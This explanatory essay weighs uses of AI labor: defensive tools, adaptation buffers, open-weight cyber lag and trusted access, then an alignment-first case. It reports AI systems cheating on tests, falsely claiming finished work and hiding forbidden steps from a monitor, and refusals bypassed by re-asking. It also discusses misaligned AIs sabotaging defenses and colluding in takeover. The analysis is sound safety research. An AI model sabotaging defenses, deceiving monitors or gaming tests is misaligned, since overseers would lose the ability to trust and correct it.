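Companies can usually make money from valuable tools, so extra effort to build one might just replace work that companies would have funded anyway, and progress would return to its old path once the effort stopped. Later AI systems might also reproduce the project for almost nothing.

Forethought accepts that these effects reduce what anyone can achieve but argues that they may take time. If the market takes a year or two to adjust, a temporary lead could still cover a critical period. People can also choose applications with little commercial demand, or work that AI will be slow to automate, such as experiments that must wait for something to grow. Demonstrating that a tool works might even attract commercial investment sooner.

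The strength of this argument depends on the application. Many firms would pay for secure software or accurate forecasts, so additional money probably brings those forward only a little. The argument is stronger for treaty inspection tools, which have only a few possible customers, all of them governments, and for pathogen monitoring, which mostly benefits people who never pay for it. Alignment research is in between, because AI companies need models that follow instructions well enough to sell but have less commercial reason to prepare for systems much more capable than those they sell now.

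Forethought claimed in April 2026 that developers could already build several very useful epistemic tools with existing models but hadn't done so. If that is right, there was still a gap in the market more than a year after Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt published their paper. But the claim depends on Forethought's own judgment of which tools would be useful, and developers may have seen the same opportunities and doubted that anyone would use the products. In that case, it would be better to work on interfaces and trust than to do more engineering.

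### Would changes in AI waste the work?

An application built for today's models may not suit the next ones. Forethought gives the example of automated translation, where deep learning made earlier tools obsolete. A group that spends two years perfecting software around one model could find that the next model doesn't need it.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend aiming for gains that come soon, before AI changes much, or investing in things that remain useful across many kinds of AI. High-quality datasets are more likely to remain useful than scaffolding for a particular model. They also advise leaving some work for later if AI will soon do it cheaply.

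Scaffolding is a reasonable choice if the danger may arrive within the life of the current models, but a dataset is better if it may arrive several generations later. Someone unsure of the date has a reason to do some of each. Forethought makes a similar point about alignment in the November 2026 article. It expects benchmarks for conceptual research to hold their value better than other direct attempts to automate that research, because later AI systems could use the benchmarks as targets.

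### Does building applications speed up AI in general?

Forethought thinks that progress on applications far from the center of AI research, such as negotiation tools, has a very small effect on when transformative AI arrives, though some people think that progress on any AI application brings it closer and leaves less time to prepare. A successful product could speed up AI development by attracting more investment, but it would also slow it down by taking talented people away from other AI work.

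Other applications, especially those that automate research, could noticeably speed up AI. For these, Forethought compares the benefit of having the application earlier with the benefit of the delay that would come from not building it. The value of a delay depends on how much better prepared the world would be at the end of it. Forethought notes that however harmful someone thinks faster AI would be, some applications could be useful enough to justify it, but this does not settle whether any particular application is worth building.

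This objection is strongest for automated alignment research, which may also be the most valuable item on their list. Cotton-Barratt's November 2026 article partly concedes it. He says that automating alignment experiments takes almost the same abilities as automating research on more capable AI, and he does not consider speeding up that automation a priority. Companies are on course to develop those abilities anyway. He would rather people work on the questions such experiments can't answer by themselves, including what to measure.

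Pathogen monitoring and DNA screening are much less exposed to the objection because they contribute little to building better AI.

### How many people should work on this now?

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested in March 2025 that perhaps 30 percent of people working on existential risk should already be making these applications a focus. They thought the share could easily rise above half by the time the applications became important.

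Forethought argues that a person who prepares a field for automation may end up directing far more AI labor than they could contribute in their own working hours. It adds that few people had explored the area, and that those who enter early have longer to build expertise. It also thinks many people can contribute more easily here than in politics, where they compete for influence over a small number of decisions and where AI may advance faster than governments can respond.

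These reasons support moving more people into the area, but they don't establish the figure of 30, and the paper gives no calculation for it. Some of the reasons also weaken as people move in, because an area with a third of the field in it is no longer neglected. The estimate concerns people rather than computing power, and it includes those who prepare alignment research for automation, so it is little help in deciding how to divide AI labor between alignment and other defenses.

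The estimate also depends on whether useful applications will have time to spread before the most dangerous systems arrive. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) considers a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI changes the world only modestly until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence. Forethought says that preparing to automate safety research would be especially important on that path. On another path, AI first improves how people find information and make decisions, so society has better tools when it faces superintelligence.

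Forethought regards the silent path as unusually dangerous but doesn't find the case for concentrating on it very convincing. It argues that present AI systems are already close to ones that could cause large changes, and that technological progress rarely jumps. If the order of events can be influenced, speeding up other uses of AI might make the silent path less likely. However, developers had still not built some useful tools by April 2026, which weakens this argument a little, because AI that could change how people make decisions doesn't do so until someone builds the product and others trust it.

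Forethought has since followed its general argument with designs. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (April 2026) proposes AI intermediaries that could receive sensitive information from each party to a negotiation without revealing it to the others. Forethought also reports that several projects from a 2025 fellowship are continuing, some with support from the Future of Life Foundation.

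## The case for preparing society before capabilities spread

Some supporters of defensive work want society to prepare for dangerous capabilities before they spread. Such a capability usually appears first in a few companies' most advanced models and only later in models that anyone can download. In between, people can see what attackers will soon be able to do, while most attackers can't do it yet. This gives defenders some warning, whereas Forethought's planners mostly have to guess when a danger will arrive.

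### Where society can intervene

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this preparation "adaptation" and defines it as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. Adaptation changes the rest of society. It excludes training a model to refuse dangerous requests, which changes what AI can do, and keeping the model private, which changes who has it. The paper compares adaptation to climate policy, where preparing for the warming that happens anyway is a separate job from cutting emissions.

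In their account, harm from AI passes through five stages. A developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation works on the last three stages. Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to sensitive files.

| Stage | Type of adaptation | Against the emails | Against attacks on critical infrastructure |
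| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous use | Avoidance: make the use harder or more costly | Keep staff names and contact details private | International agreements to find and prosecute attackers |
| Initial harm | Defense: stop the use from succeeding | Train staff, flag suspicious emails, limit who can open the files | AI that finds and repairs software flaws |
| Wider damage | Remedy: limit what follows | Keep some false documents among the real ones | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid |

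Several mediocre measures can together provide good protection. If one measure at each of the three stages independently halved the expected harm, the three together would cut it to an eighth. But AI research labor can supply only some of these measures, such as finding software flaws, and not others, such as buying a generator for a hospital.

Bernardi and colleagues also apply the scheme to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, until people can no longer oversee the important ones. Avoidance means limiting automation in high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy. Defense includes human approval, audits, and heavy investment in alignment research, which tries to make AI act as people wish even where they can't supervise it. Forethought's framework also allows for this research. Remedy means removing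 harmful AI systems from positions of power. This is the weakest part of the scheme, because people can do it only if they still have enough power.

### Why these authors don't rely on stopping the spread

Bernardi and colleagues expect that, as training gets cheaper, permanently keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands will become a less practical alternative to preparing society. They cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million, and a claim by the company Mosaic two years later that it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that. Small teams can also cheaply strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and thieves can steal a private one.

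Toner, an AI policy researcher, distinguishes two targets for policy in the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. One is the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at any given time. Those models need enormous computing clusters, so governments can find the few organizations that build them. The other is a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. The first model to reach it may be very expensive, but the cost of matching that model then falls quickly. Toner says a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

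Preventing terrorism means restricting a fixed capability. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until inspectors have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective every year.

Toner accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, and she criticizes open-source advocates who show that controls won't work but go no further. She proposes using the lag between frontier and widely available models as an "adaptation buffer". Her suggestions for this period are helping infrastructure operators rework their security, planning for recovery from large cyberattacks, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She offers these ideas as sketches because she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

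Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can keep new models private for a while, which delays the end of the buffer. Researchers can also forecast a dangerous capability before any model has it, so that preparation starts earlier. Forecasting has no downside for ordinary users, but it requires someone to act while the danger is still hypothetical.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also put resilience at the center of policy on catastrophic risk in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They extended the argument in May 2026 in the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. By then they thought restrictions could gain a few months at most. They called restrictions brittle because a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat them, whereas resilience spreads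 defenses across society.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments have done little to build resilience because it needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and the United States is bad at all of these. Restricting an AI company, by contrast, takes one decision by the executive branch. This is a serious problem for their approach, because most of what they recommend is getting thousands of institutions to adopt defenses that already exist.

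### What the authors expect from AI takeover

Narayanan and Kapoor are the least worried about takeover. Their essay's central claim is that AI is a tool people can and should stay in control of, and that this requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make matters worse. They give no probabilities and describe their view as a median outcome, so they leave room for being wrong. In slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says of people's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

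Toner, by contrast, is "much less sanguine" that adaptation would work against AI takeover. She says her argument doesn't cover it, because people have long experience of dangerous tools in bad hands but none of machines more capable than themselves. She also would not be optimistic about society's chances if several new kinds of misuse, economic disruption and a possible loss of control all came within a few years. Bernardi and colleagues say that losing control to misaligned AI could be an existential catastrophe, but they take no position on how likely any of their examples is.

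The buffer period before a dangerous capability spreads offers little protection against a misaligned frontier model, because that model has the capability from the first day. Defenses against it would have to be ready before anyone trained it.

The case for preparing against misuse doesn't depend on Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism. *AI is not normal technology* rejects their premise but says their policy conclusions may still be correct. It argues that unusually powerful AI would make it even more important not to slow down defenses while adversaries speed up their attacks.

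### How long the buffer is

Open-weight models give the best available measure of when a capability has spread, because their developers can't monitor users or take the models back. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it counts the lag from the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model.

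The "not clearly better" test is lenient. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and the open model counts as having caught up if it wins in at least 5 percent of the comparisons. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the leading open model tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because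 it rests on fewer tests.

More recently, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an Epoch index made up of cyber benchmarks to assess GLM-5.2's successor.

| Measure | Open-weight model | Estimated lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, general index, lenient test | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, general index, strict test | Best available, January to May 2026 | 6 months |
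| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Four to seven months is therefore a fair estimate for hacking. None of these figures measures biology, and AISI warns against applying its result to other capabilities.

### Why defenders may have more or less time than that

Benchmarks may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising public scores. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also keep some of their best models private, which hides part of their lead.

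An average lag is also a poor guide to how soon open models will match a sudden jump by closed ones. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. AISI's estimate of the lag compares open models with closed ones from before that jump, and AISI says it doesn't predict how soon open models will make a similar one.

The lag also depends on whether an attacker needs to succeed reliably or only once. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, which was about to become an open-weight model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests on which it was well behind the leading American models. It reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 for the American models. On a test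 of 41 browser flaws, it never gained the power to run its own code on the target, while the leading models did so about half the time.

Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The simulated network had no defenders, so failed attempts used only computing time. On a guarded network, a failure might alert the defenders.

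Computing time is also cheap. Vals, a company that tests AI, ran simulated break-ins in which an open DeepSeek model met 73 percent of its objectives and a restricted OpenAI model met 81 percent. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model. An attacker could make about ten times as many attempts with DeepSeek for the same money, and so may not need the better model.

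Defenders can lose some of their time to prepare before they know it has begun. On December 1, 2026, AISI revealed that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened simulated network with no deliberately planted way in, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older model, GPT-6 Astra, took a median of 42.6 hours. By the time the public learned of this, OpenAI already had a successor that needed 15.4 hours. The test had important limits, including the lack of a human response team and a configuration error that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to revisit their risk assessments.

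The value of a buffer depends on how long preparations take. If hospitals need twelve months to prepare for a new kind of attack, and the capability spreads six months after it first appears, they are exposed for six months. A forecast six months before the capability appears would close that gap, as would AI labor that halved the preparation time. Without either, hospitals would face the same exposure each time AI capabilities advance.

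AI labor can shorten the technical work much more than the budgeting, training and installation. On current figures, a program that starts when a capability first appears will usually finish too late, unless it only has to deliver software. Many of Toner's examples would take longer than seven months, so her call for better forecasts looks more important than her call for delay.

### What OpenAI and its foundation have promised

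The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI, has adopted much of this argument. Digital Watch's *OpenAI Foundation expands investment strategy to shape AI benefits and resilience* reported that in March 2026 the foundation planned to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. The investment was part of a $25 billion commitment to disease research and AI resilience.

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, says the company's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. The foundation still considers alignment critical, but now sees it as "only one part of the puzzle". In June, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants. The resilience program covers biological defense, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people.

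The $130 million was for grants still being completed, and Zaremba promised details later, so the figure doesn't measure money spent or defenses built. Model safety is one of the four areas it covers, but he gives no breakdown, so the total doesn't show how the foundation weighs alignment against the other three. He says AI companies already invest heavily in model safety and the foundation wants more independent institutions working on it.

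OpenAI itself relies on early access for defenders. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a plan published in June, proposes to build defenses with trusted partners "before less responsible actors can use similar capabilities for harm". That is the logic of an adaptation buffer. The plan has five parts:

- giving vetted defenders access to stronger biological AI
- speeding up drugs, vaccines and other medical countermeasures
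- building early-warning systems
- improving diagnosis and emergency response
- measuring both the risks and the benefits

The first program under the plan, Rosalind Biodefense, began on May 29, 2026. It gives approved developers and government partners free use of GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model. The Miami Herald's *OpenAI's new AI offers defense against biological threats* names two early partners: Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which combines the model with supercomputers to design medical countermeasures.

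Rosalind Biodefense may have started late by the standard of the argument for it. OpenAI had treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology since July 2025, according to the Miami Herald. If open models trailed in biology by the same four to seven months as in hacking, they would have reached that level by February 2026, three months before the program began. Nobody has established that the lag is the same, but the comparison shows how easily a company can use up its lead time while designing a program.

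Both accounts come from people describing their own organizations' work, and OpenAI also sells the technology that creates some of the risk. OpenAI says outcomes such as earlier warnings and better countermeasures should be the measure of the plan's success, but it sets no deadlines or numerical targets for them. It acknowledges that biological defense needs laboratories, factories and public health agencies as well as AI.

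### Who should get the defensive tools

OpenAI's approach is an example of trusted access. A company can check who its users are, watch what they do and withdraw access if they abuse it. None of this is possible once it has released a model's weights. When AISI tested an open DeepSeek model that sometimes refused hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

The obvious drawback is that somebody has to choose the defenders. As of early June 2026, OpenAI had published neither its vetting standards nor a full list of partners, according to the Miami Herald. The restricted programs for finding software flaws also began with large organizations, and Anthropic's first went to 13 big American firms. Kapoor and Narayanan call such programs important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies have much weaker defenses and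 often have nobody to run the tools.

Trusted access also centralizes power, which Buterin's d/acc warns against, because the companies decide who may defend themselves with the best tools. The organizations on the list always have the newest capabilities, even if, as a supporter could point out, open models match each one within months.

A small hospital's contractor can run an openly released model privately and cheaply, and no company can withdraw it or change it without warning. Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals, says the low prices help firms that want to test their own systems, according to Mediafax. But criminals get the model the same day and can start using it immediately, while the hospital first has to find someone who knows how.

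Some supporters of open models have become less sure of their position. In October 2026, a wave of critical software flaws became public in what some called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialize, though he took a report of strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working.

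Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a company gives defenders a model first and everyone else later, so that society has time to adapt. This works best where a few defenders can protect everybody. If the maker of a popular operating system finds and repairs a flaw during the restricted period, every user who installs the update benefits, including those who would never have qualified for early access. Staged release works much less well where each institution has to fix its own badly configured network. A six-month head start for a few large firms does little for a school, which needs money and a competent technician more than early access to a model.

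## The case for spending the labor on alignment first

A head start helps defenders only if the AI systems working for them do honest work. That assumption is fairly safe when the threat is a criminal with a downloaded model, but it may fail when the threat is the AI itself. People who would put alignment research first start from that possibility and argue that defenses won't hold against the most capable AI systems if those systems are misaligned. They also argue that progress on alignment improves all the work AI does afterward.

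*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) sets out the case against relying on defenses. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, copied Buterin's essay onto the forum LessWrong and commented on it passage by passage. Several other people who study AI risk joined in.

Kokotajlo agrees that protecting potential victims is better than pursuing attackers when people have the choice, but he thinks they often don't. For example, societies deal with murder by pursuing murderers because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. He thinks superintelligence is similar. People may be able to tolerate misalignment in weaker AI systems, but the most powerful ones at any given time have to be aligned.

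He accepts that careful preparation could foil a biological attack, and that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could prepare the countermeasures fast enough, but he doubts that such a rival would exist. In the ending where humanity loses, he imagines the leading companies and their AIs spending 2028 buying, absorbing or crushing their competitors. Nearly all the medical advances that Buterin expected to strengthen everyone's defenses would come from two groups of misaligned AIs, one American and one Chinese.

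The rival would also have to be close behind. Kokotajlo fears that aligned AIs six months behind the leader would lose, because the leader could find a strategy they had missed or undermine their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. But making a system safe takes time that careless competitors don't spend. He expects this "alignment tax" to delay a careful company by more than three months, which would leave its trustworthy AI too far behind to help.

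Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replied that a six-month lag seems fine, because both a takeover and the rollout of defenses would take years of physical work. If the leading AI needed three years to build enough factories and drones, a rival that started six months later would still have two and a half years. Davidson added that Buterin's view should make people more comfortable with a world where only one company solves alignment. It is also a reason not to merge all the companies into one project.

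This disagreement depends on how a takeover would happen. A six-month lag matters less if the AI has to build an army against human resistance. In *AI 2027*, the company and the government trust the AI, so they approve the industrial buildup. By the time anyone becomes suspicious, much of the construction that Davidson expects to delay a takeover is already complete.

Kokotajlo also distinguishes surviving an attack from winning a war. France might protect its power grid from a superintelligent hacker, which would help prevent a sudden total defeat. But to win the war, it would still have to beat robots and drones from the factories of both the United States and China.

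### When an untrustworthy AI builds the defenses

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, raised the more basic problem that all the best AIs in the scenario belong to one coalition, and every advanced defense would come from them. If a defense threatened to block a takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Demski also thinks it is a mistake to judge the danger by checking each attack people can imagine, since a superintelligence would probably find a better one.

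An AI could do this without building anything obviously faulty. Kokotajlo compares its position to OpenAI's. He argues that if OpenAI's leaders cared a lot about preventing concentrated power, they would develop better ways of governing the company and lobby to make them compulsory for everyone. He thinks they aren't doing this, but the public hasn't concluded that they are evil, because people disagree about what a responsible company would do. A misaligned AI could likewise run many showy defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it.

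Davidson suggested a test in which the company's employees ask the AI for the 50 most promising defenses and separately ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts produced a great idea that the AI had left out, this would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it not to.

One omission would seldom show whether an AI is deceptive. Suppose an honest AI would miss a given expert idea one time in five, while a deceptive AI would leave it out three times in five. Employees who had put the chance of deception at 5 percent should raise it to about 14 percent after one omission, and few companies would shut down their best product over a 14 percent chance. After three independent omissions, the figure would be 59 percent. But an AI that withheld only the one or two defenses that mattered would leave much less evidence.

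Kokotajlo expects the employees to have the same difficulty as OpenAI's critics. Some would decide that the AI was evil but fail to persuade enough of their colleagues, because the omissions could also come from a reasonable AI with different priorities. Lukas Finnveden, another AI risk researcher, objected that a company has far more power over its AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. He thought a fairer comparison was the US government and most of civil society pressing OpenAI together, which would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo agreed for the case where a company's whole staff distrusted the AI and wanted defenses, but he had been imagining a company where the leaders trusted it and a few junior employees were worried.

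Davidson thought a company was unlikely to make this much effort. His test also works only for ideas that human experts can have, and it would miss an AI that lists the right defense and then does the work badly. Training against omissions carries a risk too. Christiano (2026) warns in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that when developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

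The sabotage argument applies to AI systems that are able and willing to deceive their developers over a long period. Systems in the early window make mistakes and sometimes cheat on tests, but if they have no hidden plan, the defenses they help build will be about as good as their skill and their human checkers allow. Demski's point is therefore a strong reason against waiting for the most capable systems to build the defenses, but a weaker reason against starting now.

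### Whether several misaligned AIs would cooperate

Finnveden warns that having many powerful AIs instead of one may not make the world safer if all of them are misaligned, because they would probably be able to coordinate, overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Demski thinks even hundreds of leading AI companies might not produce much variety in their AIs, since they would train them on similar data with similar methods.

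Another commenter wondered whether one AI might do better by siding with humans. It could help them defeat two rival AIs in return for 80 percent of all future resources, whereas a bargain among the three AIs would give it only a third. Thane Ruthenis answered that humans couldn't enforce such a deal or check that the AI meant to keep it, and that any tool the AI supplied for checking would contain a flaw they couldn't see.

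Davidson was more hopeful about deals. Humans can make promises through legal institutions that they intend to keep, while an AI plotting to seize power by breaking the law gives its fellow plotters little reason to believe its promises. A single defector could also expose the others.

Finnveden favored offering AIs deals but wouldn't rely on them. Even if a credible offer of a large share of future resources would prevent a takeover, he thought it less than 50 percent likely that humans would make one. Once AIs passed some level of ability, people might also be unable to tell which of two AIs accusing each other was telling the truth. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent at making deals while humans might not, but noted that a few people could make an offer without the agreement of all humanity.

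How much people would have to offer an AI in return for safe behavior would depend on its goals. An AI that gained little from additional resources might accept a modest, secure offer, while one that always wanted more would compare the offer with everything it could get otherwise. Making such a deal therefore requires some knowledge of the AI's goals, and alignment researchers do not yet have a dependable way to get it.

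### Whether people build defenses in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, doubted that people would build the defenses in advance even if they could. By mid-2025, some people had reportedly developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk them out of it. He added that after Covid, governments didn't even shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in preventing the next pandemic. He said he hadn't yet read Buterin's essay and was responding to the general idea that defensive AI will stay ahead.

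Two examples can't establish how societies usually behave, and the early-access programs that AI companies have since set up for defenders are partial counterexamples. Yudkowsky's observation is most convincing for defenses that millions of people or thousands of institutions have to adopt. It also gives a committed funder a reason to pay for defenses, because markets and governments evidently won't do so unprompted. And it applies to alignment, since companies in a race have reasons to put off preparing for systems they haven't built yet.

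### Where Kokotajlo and Buterin agree

Despite his conclusion, Kokotajlo concedes several points to Buterin. He thinks a real conflict would probably be messier than the sudden annihilation in *AI 2027*, which he and his co-authors kept simple partly to save words. He agrees that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if safety depends on a balance of power. He also shares Buterin's worry about building a single dominant AI and trusting it, and would prefer to govern AI development through international coordination. He thinks that could work even if attackers generally have the advantage where AI is involved, as he believes they do.

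Kokotajlo also agrees with Buterin that longer timelines favor defense, and he said his best guess was somewhat later than the scenario's title implied.

Recent news has made a long wait look less likely. In *AI #193*, thezvi reported that Anthropic has told prospective investors it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Christiano thinks a swarm of AI systems could try to overthrow a government, and even succeed, as early as next year. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He says no available fix for AI systems that cheat and deceive is reliable yet, and he would probably slow down AI development now. These are the judgments of one expert, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself.

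Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, including who builds each defense and when. He predicted that Buterin would struggle with the dates. For example, the AI tools meant to help officials resist manipulation might not be technically possible until 2028, when the leading AI could already be working against anyone who tried to build them. Kokotajlo said he hoped he was wrong.

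### Alignment as an input to later work

Alignment research could deserve priority even if no AI ever attempted a takeover. AI systems will do much of the later research on vaccines, software and alignment itself, and people can use the results only if they have grounds to trust them. A method that makes these systems honest about weak results would improve every project they work on afterward.

The alignment of current AI systems has plenty of room for improvement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of systems overselling incomplete work and writing convincing but false proofs. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time when given impossible coding tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29 percent of samples.

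Aligning AI first matters more when people can't easily check its work. Anyone with the right instrument can measure how many particles an air filter removes, even if a dishonest AI designed it. Advice about which pathogens to prepare for, or a claim that the next AI model is safe, is much harder to check. The argument therefore supports enough early alignment work to make AI labor trustworthy where people can't check the results, but it doesn't show that easily tested defenses should wait.

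Alignment research is especially hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe a common plan for automating it. Developers start with an AI that isn't "scheming", or strategically pursuing a hidden objective. This AI helps researchers assess whether a slightly more capable successor is scheming. If the successor passes, it helps assess the next one, and so on up to superintelligence.

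Each generation thus assesses the next, and an early mistake can corrupt everything that follows. If every assessment had an independent 95 percent chance of being right, all ten assessments in a chain would be right only about 60 percent of the time. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that if people hand over alignment research completely, building the final automated researcher is the last alignment work they do, and the outcome then depends on whether that system is aligned with humanity.

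Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if none of the AIs is scheming. Researchers can't safely put a dangerous AI in charge of something important and wait to see whether it misbehaves, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge what the results imply, and human judgment on such questions is often wrong in consistent ways. An AI that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that its reviewers don't notice.

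Combining good studies can also produce false confidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new AI isn't scheming, but all rest on the same assumption. Suppose people initially put the chance of scheming at 50 percent, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the AI isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. If the shared assumption means that all ten provide only as much evidence as one, the chance is still 33 percent. AIs with the same training are more likely than a group of human researchers to share an assumption without anyone noticing.

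Later experiments would expose such errors in many fields, but in alignment the first sign of one could be a misaligned AI already in use. This strengthens the case for starting early. It also weakens the case for simply assigning more AI labor to the problem, since more papers could make people more confident without making anyone safer. The most valuable early work would be finding ways for people to check research that they couldn't have done themselves.

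### What AI labor has achieved in alignment research

AI systems have already done some alignment research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an AI agent that reduced failures such as political bias and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The fullest test so far is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 as an automated researcher and asked it to reduce ten failures in small open-weight models. The failures included deception, power seeking, invented facts and leaks of private information.

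For each failure, five copies of the AI worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The copies shared their findings on a forum. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code before it ran and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by using test data or copying the behavior of a stronger model.

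A method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. Raising the original model from 60 to 90 percent on a test, for example, would close three-quarters of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and a method that failed to improve on even one of them got a combined score of zero. Chen and colleagues also threw out methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

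According to Anthropic, the AI researchers reduced all ten failures, closing 26 to 96 percent of the gap. The methods also worked on a test the AI researchers had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check for damage to other abilities. Starting the AI from a human idea gave about the same results as letting it choose its own.

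The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted one idea and couldn't revise it, while the AI's figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflated it. Anthropic's most striking comparison is between the AI's best methods, at 85 percent of the deception gap, and the average of six human proposals, at 20 percent. Anthropic says the AI's best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than their volunteers.

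The AI labor was cheap. Each copy cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five copies for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting training. One person working eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour would cost $1,200.

The researchers' monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the AI reran an unchanged method to get a lucky score. In a few, it tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the researchers again used Opus 4.8 to look for cheating, which creates the sort of shared weakness that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitoring caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

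### Whether the results extend to more capable systems

In the main experiment, a leading AI improved models far weaker than itself, which is the reverse of the situation alignment researchers fear. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a smaller study in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the somewhat more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet closed 65 percent of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

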